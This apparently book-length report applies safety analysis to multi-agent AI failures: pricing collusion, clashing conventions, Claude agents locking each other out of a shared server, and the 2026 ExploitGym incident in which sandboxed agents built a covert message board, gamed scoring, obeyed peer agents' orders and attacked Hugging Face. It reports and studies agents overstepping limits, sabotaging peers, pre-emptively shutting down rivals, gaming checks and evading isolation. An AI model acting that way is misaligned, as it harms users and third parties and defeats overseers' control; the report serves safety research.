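| Unsafe action or combination | A program cuts its price when rivals will match the cut | All the programs keep their prices high when any of them could win customers by cutting its price |
| Loss scenario | The program underestimates how fast rivals respond | Each program has learned that rivals match every cut, so none makes one |
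| Constraint | Programs must not start a price war | Programs must not agree on prices or punish a rival for a price cut |

Before listing losses in the method's first step, the analyst therefore also has to ask who could be harmed without owning, operating or instructing any of the agents. Doshi and colleagues already begin by listing everyone with a stake in the system, but an analyst can easily stop at the people who use it. Petrol customers do not control any of the pricing programs and may not know that they exist. Each customer also loses very little. In the earlier version of the petrol study, prices rose by about 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank, where both stations in a two-station area adopted the programs. Few drivers would complain, so the sellers would get no feedback that anything was wrong.

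Someone also has to enforce the new constraint, and the sellers have little reason to. Clark and Ershov explain that in most countries, a company that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law. Authorities usually look for explicit communication between competitors, such as the messages in Anthropic's game, and tacit collusion involves none. Blaming the seller that raised the price would not work well either, because others can profit from the increase. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to pull prices up, but Claude and DeepSeek earned more by charging slightly less than Gemini.

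Telling the agents not to collude may help, but the evidence is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which prohibiting collusion in the agents' instructions did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing programs in simulated markets before companies use them, and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. The Amazon case and Lee's experiments show that the result of such a test depends heavily on which rivals the program faces. A program can pass against fixed prices, or against copies of itself, and still raise prices when it meets a different program. The authority would therefore need to know which programs compete with each other. In the German petrol market, the authority did not know this, and Clark and Ershov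 recommend starting with a census of the software that stations use.

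## Agents trained apart that follow different conventions

Pricing programs harm customers by settling on the same high price, but in many other settings everyone wants the agents to settle on the same thing, and harm comes when they don't. A convention is an arbitrary rule that works only if all parties follow the same one, such as which side of the road to drive on. Agents can pick up conventions in training without anyone choosing them or writing them down. Two developers can therefore give their agents the same goal, train both well, and still produce agents that fail when they interact.

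### How training settles on a convention

Suppose two cars meet head-on in a narrow street. They can pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. The table gives 1 point for passing and 0 for blocking the street, and both cars always get the same score.

| | Car B keeps left | Car B keeps right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car A keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Car A keeps right | 0 | 1 |

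Developers often train agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Let p be the probability that the agent keeps right. Keeping right then matches its partner with probability p, and keeping left with probability 1 − p. If p is slightly above one half, keeping right matches more often, so training raises p until the agent always keeps right. If p is slightly below one half, the agent ends up always keeping left. An untrained agent starts with p near one half, so chance determines which side it learns to keep to.

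Whichever side the agent learns to pass on, it gets a perfect score with its copies. But if half the training runs end on each side, two agents from different runs can pass each other only half the time. With k equally good conventions, the chance of a match falls to 1/k. If a task needs five separate two-way conventions, only one pair in 2^5 = 32 will agree on all of them.

### Hanabi with partners from other training runs

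Researchers have studied this problem for years with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own and has to rely on hints. Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves easily give these hints private meanings. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which one agent hints "blue" to make its partner play the first card from the left. A partner that has not learned this code may play the wrong card, and the team is allowed only a few mistakes.

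*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that the best self-play agent of the time scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. Even 20.99 overstates how well such agents coordinate, because the researchers had picked that agent for how well it played with others. Their own method, Other-Play, shuffles the colours differently for each player during training, which makes arbitrary codes useless, such as "blue" meaning "leftmost". The resulting agent also did better than the self-play agent when paired with people.

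*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that agents trained with Other-Play still scored 23.98 in three-player games with copies of themselves but only 17.36 when the three agents came from different training runs. The paper introduces a method that trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had followed a fixed, known policy, which leaves less room for private codes. With this method, the gap in scores between playing with copies and playing with separately trained agents was much smaller.

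*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods in two-player Hanabi. It pairs each agent with a copy of itself, with agents from other runs of the same method, with bots trained on games between people, and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows human players' written conventions.

| Method | With a copy | With other runs | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
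| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |

Extra randomness in training almost closed the gap between runs, yet the same agents scored only 4.41 with Will-Hanabi. The scores are low partly because Chirra and colleagues give no points to a team that makes too many mistakes. Even so, agreement between runs of one method is poor evidence of how agents will do with partners that learned another way. A developer who tests an agent against ten other runs of its own training program could see excellent results and still not know how the agent will do with a competitor's.

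### The driving experiment

In Hanabi, the agents developed their own conventions. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave two language models different conventions to see what would happen when the models interacted.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time, on questions and answers about driving. One model learned US rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle through. The other learned Indian rules, which the researchers assumed require moving left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, and people reviewed them.

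Each simulation used a two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind. A third model, GPT-4 Vision, described the scene in writing, and each driving model then chose an action such as "move to right lane" or "maintain speed". Hammond and colleagues counted a failure whenever conflicting moves blocked the ambulance.

| Pair | Failures in 40 simulations | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
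| Two GPT-3.5 models without the additional training | 2 | 5% |
| One model trained on US rules, one on Indian rules | 31 | 77.5% |

Two drivers that each picked a side at random would conflict about half the time. A failure rate well above that suggests the models consistently applied opposite rules.

However, Hammond and colleagues do not report how two models trained on the same country's rules would have performed. That comparison would have shown how much of the increase came from the conflicting rules, since the additional training may have made the models worse at the task in other ways. They caution that the set-up is simple and leaves out the complex sensors and continuous steering of real cars. Because they chose the conflicting rules themselves, the result shows how much damage a mismatch can do, but not how often developers create one by accident.

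### Driverless cars of different makers

On 1 March 2026, a driverless Waymo standing across a street in Austin, Texas, blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. The ambulance had to find another route, though The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the encounter was not a significant hindrance. The incident involved only one driverless car, so it was not a conflict between the conventions of separately trained agents.

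Robotaxis from different makers have got in each other's way. In October 2026, pedestrians in Austin filmed a stand-off between a Waymo, a Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi) and a Tesla Cybercab. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, calls it the first three-way case on film and points out that developers had trained these cars to cope with erratic human drivers, while other robotaxis are erratic in different ways. A Chinese news item, 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), adds details from the person who filmed it. The street was narrow, with parked cars on both sides. The Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of its way, and after several moves back and forth they were still stuck. The cars could not communicate with other makers' cars. About a week later, Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos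 in Austin*, described another stand-off, which began when a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane.

The agents in these cases were trained, instructed and owned separately. But the accounts rely on bystanders' videos and photographs, and none of the companies has published what its software was doing. The October stand-off looks like a conflict over who should give way, but it could also have been caused by a lack of space. The wrong-lane case started with a driving error.

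There seems to be no public record of a collision between driverless cars of different makers. The closest case is a crash in Los Angeles on 27 December 2024 between a Waymo and a Serve Robotics delivery robot. According to the crash report filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the Waymo was turning right on a green light while the robot was on the crosswalk against a don't-walk signal. The Waymo braked but hit the robot at 4 mph, and nobody was hurt. Gadget Review's *Waymo Robotaxi Collides with Delivery Robot in Los Angeles Intersection* relays that Waymo's software had classified the robot as an inanimate object. Inanimate objects do not usually start crossing roads, so this is a clear example of a controller having a wrong process model of another controller. The robot was under remote supervision, so a person may have influenced its movements.

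Agents from the same maker can also have such trouble. Landymore's *Bumper to Bumper* describes two Waymos that collided on a dead-end street in San Francisco while a third got stuck behind them.

### What each agent's process model leaves out

For the driving experiment, an STPA might read:

| Part of the analysis | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Loss | A patient dies because treatment comes too late |
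| Hazard | Cars block the path of an ambulance |
| Unsafe combination | One car moves left and the other moves right when an ambulance is approaching from behind |
| Loss scenario | Each car's process model has the other car moving to the same side as itself. Their developers trained them on different rules |
| Constraint on the cars | Every car must follow the rule of the place where it is driving |
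| Constraints on the rest of the system | The road authority must set one rule for all cars. Developers must test their cars with other developers' cars |

Each car's process model is accurate about the road and the ambulance but wrong about the other car. Testing one car alone cannot expose this error, because no other car is present. The car moves to its usual side, the ambulance passes, and the tester records a success. Testing a car with a copy of itself is even more misleading, because it looks like a test of coordination, but the copy follows the same convention, so the process model happens to be right.

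If the developers have written their conventions down, an analyst can find a conflict by asking both which way their cars move. Comparing the two airlines' manuals before Überlingen would have revealed the conflict between them. This method does not work for a learned convention like the Hanabi hint, because no developer specified or documented that "blue" means "leftmost". The analyst can still list the actions whose meaning depends on how a partner interprets them, such as a hint, a car edging forward or an order from another company's agent. Testers can then try those actions with agents trained elsewhere.

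### Language models from different developers

Developers train modern language models on much of the same human writing, so models from different companies may share conventions that separately trained self-play agents would not. The few existing tests of mixed pairs fit this idea.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested mixed teams of two models in Hanabi. xAI's Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points with copies of itself, and OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams of one Grok 3 Mini and one to four o4-minis scored between those averages. By contrast, older agents trained through self-play usually scored much lower with unfamiliar partners than either partner did with copies of itself. The paper calls its evidence preliminary. Both models also scored far below the maximum of 25, so they may have been too weak to develop elaborate conventions.

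Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave each of two models half of a puzzle and let them exchange messages. A single model with both halves could usually solve the puzzle, so the drop in score measures how much worse the models do when they have to work together. Most of the tests used copies of one model, but three pairs combined a weak OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, with a stronger one. The table averages the scores over which model spoke first.

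| Stronger model | Score with a copy of itself | Score with GPT-4.1 nano |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (also from OpenAI) | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 0.80 | 0.72 |

GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35 when paired with a copy of itself. GPT-5 showed no visible advantage as a partner from having the same developer, but Sun and colleagues note that one same-developer pair is too few to detect an effect.

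Their tests with copies show that conventions can cause trouble even between identical models that are free to talk. The puzzles allowed several equally good ways to describe the same thing, such as different starting corners for the coordinates of a grid. All 11 models tested had their largest losses on spatial puzzles, which depend most on agreeing on such a system. In failed conversations, the agents often made claims that neither half of the puzzle supported, did not ask for missing facts, or accepted an answer without checking it. Telling the agents to avoid these habits recovered about 38% of the lost score.

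Chirra and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on current models. They asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write programs that play cooperative games, including the card games Hanabi and Yokai and the cooking game Overcooked V2. Each model was told to make its program work well with partners that others had written independently. It had up to two hours to write and revise the program, and could test it only with copies of that program.

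In one Overcooked V2 kitchen where partners have to form a convention during play, ordinary self-play agents scored 145 with copies of themselves and −81 with agents from other runs. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 and 172 in the same two pairings. Programs written by models from different companies also worked together, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 doing best. In Overcooked V2 and Yokai, these mixed pairs beat the best earlier results for agents from separate runs of one method.

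To check whether the models had memorized published solutions to these games, Chirra and colleagues quizzed them about the six kitchens. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the kitchens, yet its programs outscored every earlier method in the comparison. The programs also worked together in two new kitchens. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though general knowledge that the models share may explain part of it.

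### Whether a stronger model can adapt in time

Hammond and colleagues expect failures between agents with the same goal to become rarer as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, except when agents must decide without time to communicate.

Adapting is also harder when both agents do it. If two cars have chosen opposite sides and each notices this and switches, they end up on opposite sides again. If each switches independently with probability q, they match on the next try only when exactly one switches, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q). This is at most one half, so they need at least two more tries on average. If one car always stays and the other always switches, they match at once, but then they need a convention about who switches. Two agents in a long game have time for a few failed attempts, but two cars in front of an ambulance may not.

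There is good evidence that stronger models do adapt. An earlier study by Hayler and colleagues, which used models such as GPT-5.2, found that programs written by language models coordinated badly with unfamiliar partners even in simple games. Chirra and colleagues got much better results with newer models and more opportunity to revise the programs, and in their own tests the weaker models did worse. Some of the programs detect when a partner departs from a convention and then try to establish a new one. Claude Fable 5.1's program scored 14.87 with Will-Hanabi, although nobody had described Will-Hanabi's conventions to it, compared with about 5 for Off-Belief Learning.

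But these models had explicit instructions to prepare for strangers. When Chirra and colleagues told them to get the highest score with copies instead, the more capable models produced programs with a larger gap between their scores with copies and with strangers. More capable models were better at whichever task they had, including developing a private code. A company that trains its agents to work in teams of their own kind gives them a goal close to scoring well with copies, so its next model could work worse with other companies' agents than its last.

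Other studies give reasons for caution. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) analysed 400 conversations between agents solving puzzles together and found that unsuccessful pairs kept repeating failed strategies despite feedback. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) tested eight models, each in teams of ten copies of the same model, and found that a model's general ability did not predict how well its team cooperated. GPT-5-mini, for instance, often submitted its own work at the right time but answered only 45% of its teammates' requests. Neither study included the newest models, and the second is more about willingness to help than about conventions.

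If a convention is written down, developers can give it to an agent instead of relying on the agent to guess it, but this helps only with partners that follow the convention. When Chirra and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 a description of the conventions that Will-Hanabi follows, its program's score with that bot rose from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself. The same description slightly lowered the program's score with the bots trained on human games, from 19.34 to 18.17.

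## Coding agents with incompatible tasks on one server

The two driving models that blocked the ambulance had the same goal but learned different rules. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on the reverse case, in which copies of one model had tasks that could not all succeed.

The researchers put a Python program on a server and gave three copies of a Claude model access to it. They told one copy to rewrite the program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. Each run lasted up to four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs per model. The agents had the same training and the same owner, and differed only in their instructions. They belonged to the singular tier because one organisation ran everything.

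Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents stopped each other's programs, shut each other out of the server and disguised their own code, and grew more aggressive as the conflict went on. In one run, Mythos Preview considered cutting off the others' access. In its reasoning, it described this as "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

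Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to resolve the conflict. Some runs reached none of these outcomes.

| Model | How the runs ended |
| --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force or never settled |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours |
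| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce, most within two hours |

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. Anthropic found that the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. In some runs, an agent won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce, and Anthropic counted the run as a truce. On a real server, somebody could already have lost a day's work because of an hour's lockout. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may use force sooner.

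The experiment doesn't show how often agents would clash like this in ordinary use, because the researchers built the conflict into the tasks. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), an independent commentary, points out that the researchers also gave the agents full administrator rights, and that the two conditions rarely occur together in normal use. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real deployment inspired the design, but describes no specific case. A little evidence comes from outside the experiment. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for those models, mentions cases in which Mythos 5 tried to shut down other agents that shared its resources, so that they would not shut it down first.

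### Truces that dropped the users' instructions

In many of the truces, agents apologized in files or in notes attached to their code changes. They removed their hostile code, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" but that it had behaved badly.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter themselves by agreeing to compare how well the program performed in each language and keep the best version. In one run, the Rust agent proposed this after reasoning that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself not to look as if it was choosing measurements that favored Rust. The losing Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and abandoned the tasks their users had given them.

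One program could not move to three languages at once, so at least one user had to be disappointed. The contest measured performance, which may not have been what mattered to the users. A team might want Go because its staff know Go, for example. When the agents instead asked a person to decide, someone who knew the users' reasons could choose. Anthropic does not report how many truces were of each kind, so readers cannot tell from the 98% figure how often Mythos 5 left the decision to people.

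As in Anthropic's pricing game, whether this cooperation counts as a success depends on whose losses the analyst lists. The contest succeeded if the analyst counts only a broken server as a loss, but it failed two of the three users if not getting the work they asked for also counts.

### The controller that nobody appointed

A diagram of the control structure shows three users each instructing an agent, and all three agents controlling the same program. Nobody above the users decides what should happen to the program. In STPA-Teaming's terms, this is an overlap in authority, like the shop's agent and the delivery team's agent both refunding the broken lamp.

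| Part of the analysis | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Losses | People who depend on the program cannot use it. A user does not get the work they asked for |
| Hazard | The program on the server keeps changing, or is in a language that nobody with authority over it has chosen |
| Unsafe combination | Two or more agents replace the program with their own versions during the same period |
| Loss scenario | Each agent has a different target language and does not know about the others. It finds its work undone, takes this for sabotage and fights back, which undoes the others' work |
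| Constraint on the users | One person must own the program and choose its language before any agent starts |
| Constraint on the agents | An agent that finds somebody else's changes must stop and ask its user |
| Constraints on the server | Only an agent that the owner has approved may replace the program. No agent may change another's access |

The loss scenario starts with a false belief about sabotage that becomes partly true as the agents act on it. Suppose the Rust agent installs its version as instructed, which removes the Go version. The Go agent's process model doesn't include another agent with a different task, so the Go agent concludes that someone is sabotaging its work. It then blocks the Rust agent, which now has good evidence that it is being obstructed. As in the flash crash, each response produces the signal that triggers the next one. The agents that escaped this loop did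 so by working out that the others were following conflicting instructions.

The constraint on the users would have prevented the conflict entirely, because two of the three agents would never have started. The constraints on the server are a backup. On their own, they would stop the agents from interfering with each other but would not settle which language is right. If the server let one agent claim the program, the language would depend on which agent arrived first, and two users would still not get what they asked for.

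Claiming tasks works much better when the tasks are compatible. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 Anthropic agents, one leading and 999 helping, that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, and used a shared database to claim tasks and record finished work. The sandboxes also kept the agents from competing for memory, disk space and processing power. When about 100 agents shared one machine instead, shortages of these resources forced more than half of the runs to stop or restart. But all the agents were working towards the same theorem, so the result doesn't show that a database would help agents whose users want different things.

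*Worse Together* tested that harder case, with a separate agent for each user. In one setting, agents for 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other finished jobs worth 30% of the best achievable total, while a single Opus 5 agent serving all the researchers reached 64%. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams' results at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice.

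A lead does not always help, though. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game together, appointing one of them chief executive made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce* attributes this to the chief executive's lack of real power, such as the power to cancel work. That can't be the whole explanation, since the leads that could only advise lacked that power too and still helped. Those leads did have a clear aim, to get the most valuable work done by morning.

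The kind of task matters too. *Worse Together* also had agents place group orders and bookings in which one user had made a special request, and reran the attempts in which the team had ignored it. With Opus 5, 46% of these reruns succeeded with no changes, and 47% succeeded when only a lead could place the order. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded. The block addressed the cause of the failures, since a lead could still miss the message.

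### Why copies make the same mistake

In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the agents' tasks were compatible, but the agents had to submit jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly wrote programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Requesting a place frequently helps an agent when the others ask less often, because it has more chances to claim one that comes free. When every agent does this, none gains an advantage and the requests use up the bandwidth.

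Anthropic explains the pile-up by how little its agents vary. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, the software around it, and its context, meaning the instructions and information it has received. If all of these are the same or similar, the agents tend to act alike even when they have a huge range of options. Anthropic gives several other examples:

- Of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their separate copy of the code exactly the same name.
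- In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".
- When asked to create something impressive, over half of a group built one of the same two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.
- In a repeated game that rewards cooperation but tempts each player to cheat, the agents all cheated at the same time and lowered everyone's score.

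Being alike helps agents when they need to follow one convention, such as keeping to the right, but hinders them when they need to do different things, as the two crews at Überlingen needed to.

A small model shows what this does to risk. Suppose ten agents share a queue that can handle 100 requests a second. A patient agent sends one request a second and an impatient one sends 30. Three impatient agents and seven patient ones send 97 requests, which the queue can handle, but four impatient ones and six patient ones send 126, which it cannot. Let p be the probability that an agent is impatient. If the agents choose independently, the chance of an overload is the chance that at least four are impatient:

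1 − [(1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9 + 45p²(1 − p)^8 + 120p³(1 − p)^7]

If they are copies that always make the same choice, either all ten are impatient or none is, so the chance is simply p.

| Chance that an agent is impatient | Overload if agents choose independently | Overload if all make the same choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 20% | 12% | 20% |
| 50% | 83% | 50% |

When impatience is rare, copies of one agent are much more likely to overload the queue than independent agents, even though each agent is equally likely to be impatient. Testing is most likely to miss this case, since nine out of ten tests of a single agent would find a patient one. When impatience is common, a varied group is more likely to cause an overload, because a few impatient agents are enough and such a group almost always contains them.

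Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to cooperate. A request limit enforced by the queue avoids that uncertainty. If the queue accepted no more than ten requests a second from each agent, ten agents could never exceed 100 a second, whatever they did.

### Would different models do better?

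In each of Anthropic's server runs, all three agents were copies of the same version of Claude. *Worse Together* compared models from several developers, but each team again used a single model. When the agents shared the computing budget, those based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did.

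This is some evidence that models differ in how readily they interfere with each other, but it does not show that Opus 5 is generally safe to run alongside other agents. In the group orders and bookings, Opus 5 agents overrode another user's request at least once in 72% of runs, compared with 65% and 77% for the two GPT-5.6 models. The evidence is also limited because Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the owners of the stopped jobs had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgments against people's. A developer who rewards a model for the team's total score could train it to interfere, since runs with unconsented interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

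Mixing models on Anthropic's server could make a truce more or less likely. Agents that think differently are less likely to all make the same mistake, and one of them might realise that nobody is hostile. But all three agents must agree to a truce, so one that keeps escalating can prevent it. If two Mythos 5 agents shared the server with an Opus 4.6 agent, the two Mythos 5 agents might make peace with each other and lock out the Opus 4.6 agent.

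Model variety has a clearer benefit for supervision. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) argues that an AI monitor should be a different model from the agents it monitors, ideally from a different family. If something on a shared server misleads an agent, it may mislead a monitor built on the same model in the same way.

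Training agents to give way more easily also carries a risk. Anderson warns that agents that readily drop their own task for one a group assigns them are more likely to collude on a large scale, while agents that hold to their task too firmly may take extreme measures to finish it. The Go and TypeScript agents that conceded the contest first attacked the other agents, then let them decide the outcome. They would have done neither if they had gone back to their users when they first found their work undone.

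## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face: agents that were meant to be isolated

Anthropic deliberately put its three agents on one server. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test in which it intended every agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. Nobody had told them to attack anything outside the test.

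Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI. They and OpenAI agreed on the seven questions they would answer, but OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could redact non-public information. The three could not read all the material themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it made errors and say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

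### From impossible tasks to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. Each agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, with no internet access and no approved way to communicate.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in a service that all the agents used to install software. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files through this improvised message board.

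The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, but the agents spent days trying to get around one because their process model of the scoring system was wrong.

Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. They had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scoring system, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Scoring was the main motive for about 60 of them. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely.

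OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. The two accounts are compatible, since records of earlier attempts could have revealed both solutions and details of the scoring. OpenAI also agrees that many agents continued the attack because of the imagined check, and has established that doing so did not improve their scores. When it reviewed the main model's training, OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common as training went on, and that training had rewarded some of it.

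### The structure OpenAI assumed and the one that existed

| | What the test assumed | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Links between agents | None | Agents exchanged messages through the shared software service |
| Source of instructions | OpenAI | OpenAI and other agents |
| What agents could affect | Their own sandbox and the program they had to break into | Also the shared service, outside companies and some of OpenAI's research systems |
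| What one agent's result measured | That agent's ability | Possibly the combined work of many agents |

A diagram of the assumed structure would show software packages going from the service to each agent. But agents could also leave traces in the service that other agents could read, which made it an unplanned channel. Even before any agent left a message, agents could see what others were downloading. OpenAI found in its technical report on the incident that such channels often began during training, when an agent wrote a note for its own use or to test a system. Other agents found the note and realised that there were other agents. An unplanned channel can therefore start without any attempt to communicate, as long as one agent can change something that another can observe, like the trading volume in the flash crash.

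Some agents also gained authority over others through the messages. One agent gave out about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Agents developed rules for pausing or vetoing each other's plans, and these sometimes prevented harm. For example, when one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped the idea.

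In another case, an agent had recognised that its task did not permit it to run code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. In STPA's terms, it obeyed a control action from a controller that had no authority over it.

### The missing feedback

OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so it could measure the models' full abilities. Its monitors, which read agents' reasoning and flag misconduct, did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

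Even without those monitors, OpenAI had several earlier signs of trouble:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of the board's existence or importance |
| 27 June | Security staff traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using a message board | Staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop |
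| 4 to 6 July | Heavy use by agents made the shared service unavailable | OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and connected them to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

Some staff had therefore recognised the first board, but the people deciding how to respond to the outage did not know about it. Similarly, at Überlingen, the Karlsruhe controller saw the alarm but could not reach Zurich. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and the agents had a new board a day later. Erasing the messages had not changed the model, which had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI thinks training had reinforced the model's habit of using improvised channels.

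No agent alerted a person either, though a search of the transcripts found between three and six that considered reporting the misconduct to one. One noted that there was no user to notify. Others reported problems to the message board, as if it were in charge. An approved way to contact staff would have added a missing feedback path, though agents that wanted to keep cheating might not have used it.

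Hugging Face also found gaps in its own alerts. The main break-in happened on a Saturday. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company has since improved its alerting so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### A similar case in British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller case later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

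One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Agents in later runs found and used what it had left. Anderson describes this as Mythos 5 instances coordinating across test runs.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything. Their unplanned channel was a public website, so isolating AISI's own computers from each other would not have closed it. AISI had no live monitoring designed for this test. It discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after the activity began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. It stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

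### Did contact make the agents behave worse?

The message board may have made agents behave worse, or it may mostly have attracted agents that were already misbehaving. Anderson thinks it made the problem worse, but points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Consistent with this, only a small minority of the agents in the test used the board, and nearly all the tasks they discussed were ones that no model had solved.

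When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined it. Many had been working on other ways to cheat until an agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Contact with other agents clearly gave them new abilities. It is less clear whether contact made them more willing to do harm, because an agent that was ready to cheat might have attacked Hugging Face earlier if it had known how.

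The best evidence of a change in willingness comes from the agents' reasoning. The agent that received the "GO" order recognised that it lacked permission but went ahead. Another agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, sometimes under pressure. But others refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

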